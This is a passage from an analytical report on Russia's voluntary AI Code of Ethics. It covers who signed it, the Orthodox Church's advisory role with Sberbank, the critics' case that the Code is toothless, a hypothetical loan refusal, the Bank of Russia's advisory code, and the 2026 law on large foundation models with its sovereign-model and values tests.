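The total is also a poor measure of how much of Russia's AI the Code covers. The register includes the bank VTB, Gazprom and Russian Railways, but also Volgograd's planetarium and its regional puppet theatre. At least one organisation, Rosatom's Technical Academy, appears twice.

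In 2025, more than 50 signatories, about one in twenty, were international companies. Several Belarusian organisations have joined, and 15 foreign companies signed at a Russia–Africa forum in 2023. The Commission's chairman attended the first meeting of Uzbekistan's advisory council on AI in October 2022, where the Code was on the programme, according to the AI Alliance's *Code of Ethics presented to the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The Alliance also reports that a memorandum on AI ethics with Iran was signed in Tehran.

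An International Expert Council of 40 people from 23 countries is preparing a document on how different cultures apply ethical principles to AI. Twelve of the countries are African, and neither the United States nor China has a member. Most of the foreign members come from small companies, universities and non-profits, so the Code does not yet reach the leading foreign AI developers. Two of the council's three Russian members, Neznamov and Fokina, work for Sberbank.

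### The Advisory Council and the Church

A separate Advisory Council brings religious representatives into the discussion. The AI Alliance lists 30 Council members: Fokina, all 22 members of the Commission, five representatives of Russian Orthodox bodies, a rabbi and a mufti. Anyone can send the Council questions about the moral side of technology.

One of the Orthodox members is Archpriest Alexander Abramov, secretary of the Church's Synodal Commission on Bioethics and High Technologies. He met Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin at AI Journey on 28 November 2026, and Neznamov also attended. According to the Synodal Commission, Abramov said the Church and Sber already cooperate through the national ethics Commission and the "jointly organised" Advisory Council. He apparently did not distinguish sharply between working with these national bodies and working with the bank.

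Sber asked the Church to help it balance priorities in developing Russian models, according to РИА Новости's *"Сбер" и РПЦ обсудили на AIJ совместную деятельность* (2026). Abramov wanted to cooperate on education and adjusting Russian generative models to correctly reflect spiritual and moral values, including the God-given dignity of the person. Vedyakhin described Sber's model as "sovereign", meaning trained, tuned and censored in Russia from the start. He said that Chinese, American and Russian models would give three different answers to the same question, "but we know where the truth is".

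This would extend the ethics work to a new subject, because Abramov and Vedyakhin were discussing which answers a model should give. The Commission's advice on transparency and simulations mostly concerns what developers disclose and whose consent they obtain. A user who asks GigaChat a moral or historical question would have good reason to want to know whether the Church had helped shape the reply.

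## Does the Code constrain anyone? The critics' case and the replies

Different critics have made different parts of the case that the Code is toothless. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Nobody can enforce the Code.
2. Its wording is too loose for anyone to test a company against it.
3. The companies it covers run the body that applies it.
4. It took the place of binding rules.

The critics' case depends mostly on the claim about binding rules. A weak code does little harm where the law already protects people from bad uses of AI, but much more if a government treats it as a reason not to legislate.

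### Can anyone enforce it?

Three of Sberbank's own experts, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, agree that the Code is non-binding and note that companies are free to join (*What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, 2025). Neznamov also chairs the Commission, which has never publicly expelled a signatory for a breach.

The Code does offer an incentive, since membership may count when an organisation seeks state support. The relevant clause covers following the Code as well as joining it, so a ministry could ask applicants for evidence that they follow it. But no assessment of any signatory is public, so in practice an official can easily check only whether the applicant is on the register.

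The same clause also covers dealings between AI Actors, so a hospital buying diagnostic software could copy some of the Code's rules into its contract and sue a supplier that broke them. The court would be enforcing the contract, not the Code, but the supplier would have a real reason to comply.

Supporters also expected the Code to help prepare for legislation. On the day of the signing, Anna Serebryanikova, president of Russia's Big Data Association, told TASS that self-regulation was an important stage before government regulation. She added that the declaration would achieve little unless companies and the government changed their processes. An earlier Russian code, on the ethics of using data, had gained 40 corporate supporters in almost two years.

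### Is the wording too loose?

In August 2022 Ludmila Bogatyreva, head of digital solutions at the agency Polylog, told TASS that ambiguous wording made the Code's rules hard to understand. She gave the example of human oversight "where reasonably applicable", saying nobody had defined what was reasonable. She wanted clearer rules and a sound regulatory foundation.

Under clause 2.3 of *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, AI Actors must act to prevent or limit "morally unacceptable" consequences that they can reasonably foresee. They are to decide what is morally unacceptable by using the Code itself, including its Commission and ethics officers, so a developer who consults the Code for the phrase's meaning is referred back to the Code.

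Serebryanikova's remarks are a partial defence of such language. She thought ethical norms were hard to turn into rigid rules because they need judgement and some social agreement. The drafters also allowed industries to add detail, as medicine has done, and some of the Commission's recommendations are quite specific, such as the request that developers provide approximate error rates. But those recommendations are optional, so a company that doesn't meet them can say it never agreed to them.

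Some clauses are already clear enough. Clause 4.1 requires AI Actors to use a system for its declared purpose and in its prescribed field. If a bank declared that a model was for setting credit card limits and then used it to decide on mortgages, anyone with the documents could identify the breach. Bogatyreva's criticism is fair for the clauses on oversight and moral consequences, but not for the whole text.

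### Do the companies judge themselves?

Sberbank staff serve as the Commission's chair and executive secretary, and the industry's association runs the secretariat. The reply is that university staff, doctors and lawyers also sit on the Commission, and that only one of its 22 members is from Sber. Developers also know things outsiders don't, such as which failures are common and which safeguards work.

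This answer is reasonable for drafting guidance, where outsiders can object to a weak draft. The signatories did send back the first recommendation on self-driving cars. The answer is less convincing for complaints. A professor on the Commission can restrain a company only if the Commission considers a case about that company, and the secretariat and the chairman shape the agenda. No case has been published, so there is no way to know how the members would vote on one involving Sber.

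### Did the Code replace binding rules?

The main academic support for this claim comes from Papyshev and Yarime's study *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (online December 2022, print June 2024). They interviewed 50 policymakers, AI company representatives and academics in Russia. According to the abstract, big technology companies strongly influenced Russia's approach because they saw an opportunity to avoid oversight by removing concrete regulatory measures from the policy.

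Papyshev and Yarime call the result a "regulatory gift", meaning a rule, or the absence of one, that favours an industry because the government believes the public will benefit. They say the Russian government did this deliberately because it put local innovation ahead of consumer protection. They see it as part of a wider policy of lifting regulatory barriers to protect the local IT sector from sanctions. They also warn that it creates an opportunity for ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical commitments to look responsible or to avoid regulation, without changing its conduct.

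Interviews suit this kind of question because lobbying leaves few public records, and the people who took part can describe who wanted which measure removed. If officials, company staff and academics independently gave the same account, that would be good evidence of influence.

But interviews can't establish what the government would have done without the companies. It had its own reasons for light regulation and had put them in writing in 2019 and 2020, before the Code existed, so the companies may have been pushing for something it already wanted. An opportunity for ethics washing doesn't show that any particular company took it. To show that, a researcher would need to compare a company's products or decisions before and after it signed. The study also came out only about six months after the first Commission was elected, too early to judge most of the Commission's work.

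Neznamov and colleagues offer the fullest reply from Sber's side, although their article is a survey of Russian regulation and does not answer Papyshev and Yarime directly. They describe Russia's approach as a hybrid of law, ethics and technical standards, in which the Code is only one part. Their examples of binding rules include:

- **Medicine:** the state must register software that counts as a medical product, and AI systems have had their own registration rules since 2020.
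- **Recommender systems:** under a 2023 law, websites must disclose that they use algorithms to recommend content and publish the rules by which these work.
- **Regulatory sandboxes:** companies that test AI under temporary exemptions from ordinary rules must, since 2024, insure their liability for harm to people or property.

These laws exist regardless of who lists them, and they show that Russia does not rely on ethics alone. But they cover only particular uses of AI and leave large gaps. The article also describes much of the government's regulatory programme as removing barriers and giving developers access to data, which fits Papyshev and Yarime's description of a gift rather well.

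### A hypothetical loan refusal

Suppose a 62-year-old woman applies for a loan through the app of a bank that has signed the Code, and the bank's AI rejects her application within a minute.

A bank customer may not know that an AI made a decision about her. Clause 2.5 of the Code only recommends telling her, and even if the bank does, the Code does not guarantee that she can talk to an employee instead.

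She then wants to know why she was refused, but no clause entitles her to the reasons. Clause 6.1 recommends that the bank give users reliable information about the system's limitations. She might learn from this that the model makes mistakes, but not whether it made one in her case.

If she suspects that her age counted against her, she can point to clause 1.4, which requires the bank to have checked for intentional discrimination. Clause 2.6 may help her more, because it requires AI Actors to use high-quality and representative data. A bank that trained its model on very few borrowers over 60 could fall short of this duty without intending to discriminate, but she has no right to see the data.

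Clause 3.1 lets the bank decide whether an employee should be able to reverse the refusal, though clause 3.2 stops the bank from blaming the algorithm. The applicant can write to the bank's ethics officer or to the Commission, but neither the Code nor the Commission's rules give her a right to have the application reconsidered.

Existing law offers firmer protection. Article 16 of the personal data law generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal consequences for a person or affect their rights and legitimate interests. Explaining the rule in *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), the law firm BGP Litigation describes an exception for written consent but considers such consent almost impossible to obtain where AI is involved.

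That may be too pessimistic about banks, which already ask applicants to agree to a lot of paperwork. If the woman gave valid written consent with her application, the ban would not help her. If she didn't, she could argue that the bank broke the law by leaving the decision entirely to a machine. The bank might answer that nobody has a right to a loan, though "legitimate interests" is a broader term than rights. Her best argument comes from a data protection law that predates the Code.

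### The opposite complaint

Some critics think Russia has too much AI ethics. In a front-page editorial, Nezavisimaya gazeta (2024) warned that ethical rules could crush AI while the technology was still mostly at the start-up stage in Russia. The newspaper contrasted Russia's roughly 10,000 AI-equipped industrial robots with China's dominance of the robot market, and recalled the Soviet campaigns against genetics and cybernetics. It quoted Sergei Markov, a developer of Sber's GigaChat, who said that attempts to restrict AI could pose much greater risks than a dangerous superintelligence.

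The editorial discusses the European Union's AI law and a declaration by HSE University but gives no example of a Russian product that an ethics rule stopped or delayed. The Soviet comparison is also weak, because those campaigns had state power behind them. The Code could still put conscientious companies at a disadvantage, because they would spend time on checks that careless competitors skip.

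Developers seem fairly relaxed about regulation. Neznamov and colleagues cite surveys in which the share who saw it as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, as the Code came into use.

### The Bank of Russia also chooses advice

The Bank of Russia, which regulates the country's banks, had a chance to fill the gap in lending. In July 2025 it sent financial institutions its own AI ethics code, according to its *Five principles for using AI* (2025). The principles are human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. Under the code, institutions should tell clients when they are dealing with AI, let them refuse, and regularly check the quality of their systems.

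This code is also advisory. Stanislav Korop, acting director of the bank's financial technology department, said soft regulation was the most appropriate option "at the current stage", after a study of foreign trends and discussions with market participants. The critics have a good point about lending, since a regulator considered the matter and chose advice over binding rules. There is no sign that the national Code caused this choice.

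In August 2026 large banks were signing a memorandum to join the Bank of Russia's code, according to NewsProm's *Банки присоединяются к Кодексу нейросетевой этики ЦБ* (2026). The report names VTB but not Sber, so it is unclear whether Sber has joined.

### The AI law of 2026

In March 2026 the government published a draft law that would have addressed much of the critics' case. It covered developers, operators, service owners and users of AI in general. Officials could have carried out unscheduled inspections of operators and issued binding orders. Developers would have had to remove features that could lead to discrimination based on behaviour or personal characteristics. The table compares the rights the draft would have given citizens, as BGP Litigation describes them, with what the Code offers the refused borrower.

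| What she might want | The Code | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| To know that AI decided | Recommended in critical areas | A right, if no human took part in the decision |
| An explanation of the decision | No specific clause | A right |
| Review by a human | "Should" be possible where reasonable | A right |
| An appeal | She can write to the Commission | A right to appeal before going to court |
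| Compensation | A person or company must answer for the consequences | A right, if unlawful use of AI caused harm |

BGP Litigation still found the draft weaker on automated decisions than the existing personal data law. The draft relied on notice and appeal, whereas Article 16 of that law bans such decisions by default. The draft also did not specify how explainable a decision had to be.

By June the government had rewritten the bill. SecurityLab, citing the news outlet RBC in *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер»* (2026), reported that it had been cut from 21 articles to 13 and now covered support for large models instead of control over AI in general. The new version dropped mandatory labelling of AI-generated content. The oil company Rosneft, the grid operator Rosseti, MegaFon, Wildberries, Russ and industry associations had opposed the earlier version. They objected to requirements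 that certain models be trained only on Russian data and developed only by Russian citizens, and warned that these would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20–40%.

This resembles the process Papyshev and Yarime described, in which companies objected and concrete measures then disappeared. But Sber is not among the companies named, and the reported objections concerned data and staff, not a borrower's right to an explanation. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a presidential council on civil legislation also criticised the original draft.

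The State Duma took the new bill through all three readings in two days and passed it on 8 July, according to CNews. President Putin signed it, and the official portal published it on 26 July, as reported in Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law took effect on 1 September 2026, but the provisions on developers' duties, special categories of model and labelling do not take effect until 1 March 2027, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

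The law covers only "large foundation models", which have at least a billion parameters (the internal values a model learns in training) and can perform many different tasks. Kirill Chernovol of the Gaidar Institute, an economic research centre, points out in *Новые законы в России* (2026) that a bank's system for assessing borrowers would be too small and specialised to qualify, though its mistakes can still affect people's property rights. Even if a bank used a large model for lending, the law's specific safety duties would apply to certain developers and would not require anyone to explain the decision to the applicant.

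#### What the law means for Sber

Sber has more to gain from the law than most companies. The law creates two categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, whose developers can receive state support. Both kinds must come from a company under Russian control and process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. A sovereign model's developer must also carry out every stage of development itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training.

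Sber passes the ownership test because the state controls it. RBC's sources thought that Sber's model met the criteria for sovereign status and that Yandex's met the criteria for national status.

The support may be financial or take the form of property, guarantees or information, according to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026). The government may also reserve some uses, probably including state information systems, for these two categories. Existing systems have until September 2032 to switch if they keep their data in Russia. Developers may train sovereign and national models on lawfully obtained or freely accessible works without infringing copyright.

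In return, a developer with either status must secure its model, set rules for operating it, and document its main features and limits. These duties roughly match the Code's clauses on information security, intended purpose and reliable information. To that extent, the supporters who expected ethical norms to become law were right. But the duties apply only to developers of sovereign and national models, so a company can avoid them by forgoing the status and its benefits.

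The law strengthens developers' position on AI ethics. According to the law firm Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), the support measures include letting developers of sovereign and national models help draft ethical rules for AI and proposals for state policy. Sber already did both through the AI Alliance, but once GigaChat has the status, Sber could cite a federal law as the basis for doing so. This is close to a regulatory gift in Papyshev and Yarime's sense, although the government has attached conditions to it.

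### The values test

To become sovereign or national, a model must also comply with Russian legislation and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Under the Code's first clause, developers were already supposed to take account of moral, spiritual and cultural values and of the traditions of peoples and social groups. Of the Code's ethical themes, this one has come closest to becoming an official test, well ahead of fairness to borrowers.

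Chernovol warned that nobody had yet defined the criteria, which left developers uncertain and gave officials wide discretion, including room for corruption. In August, Business FM reported, citing Vedomosti, that testing laboratories would assess the models (*В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность*, 2026). Taking the test would be voluntary, but passing it would open access to state support, including public procurement, so a developer that wants government customers would have little choice.

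The digital ministry published draft rules on 27 November 2026. It had prepared them with industry representatives, according to CNews's *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026). The drafts set out how a model obtains sovereign or national status, and one covers how models are checked against legislation and traditional values, according to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей* (2026). An expert who spoke to Business FM thought the bureaucracy could slow Russian models down. Nezavisimaya gazeta had raised the same worry earlier, but the cause it gave was less plausible.

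The drafts are still open for public discussion, so GigaChat's status under them is not settled. Because they implement a law on large models, they would not cover a small credit-scoring system even if the ministry adopted them in full.
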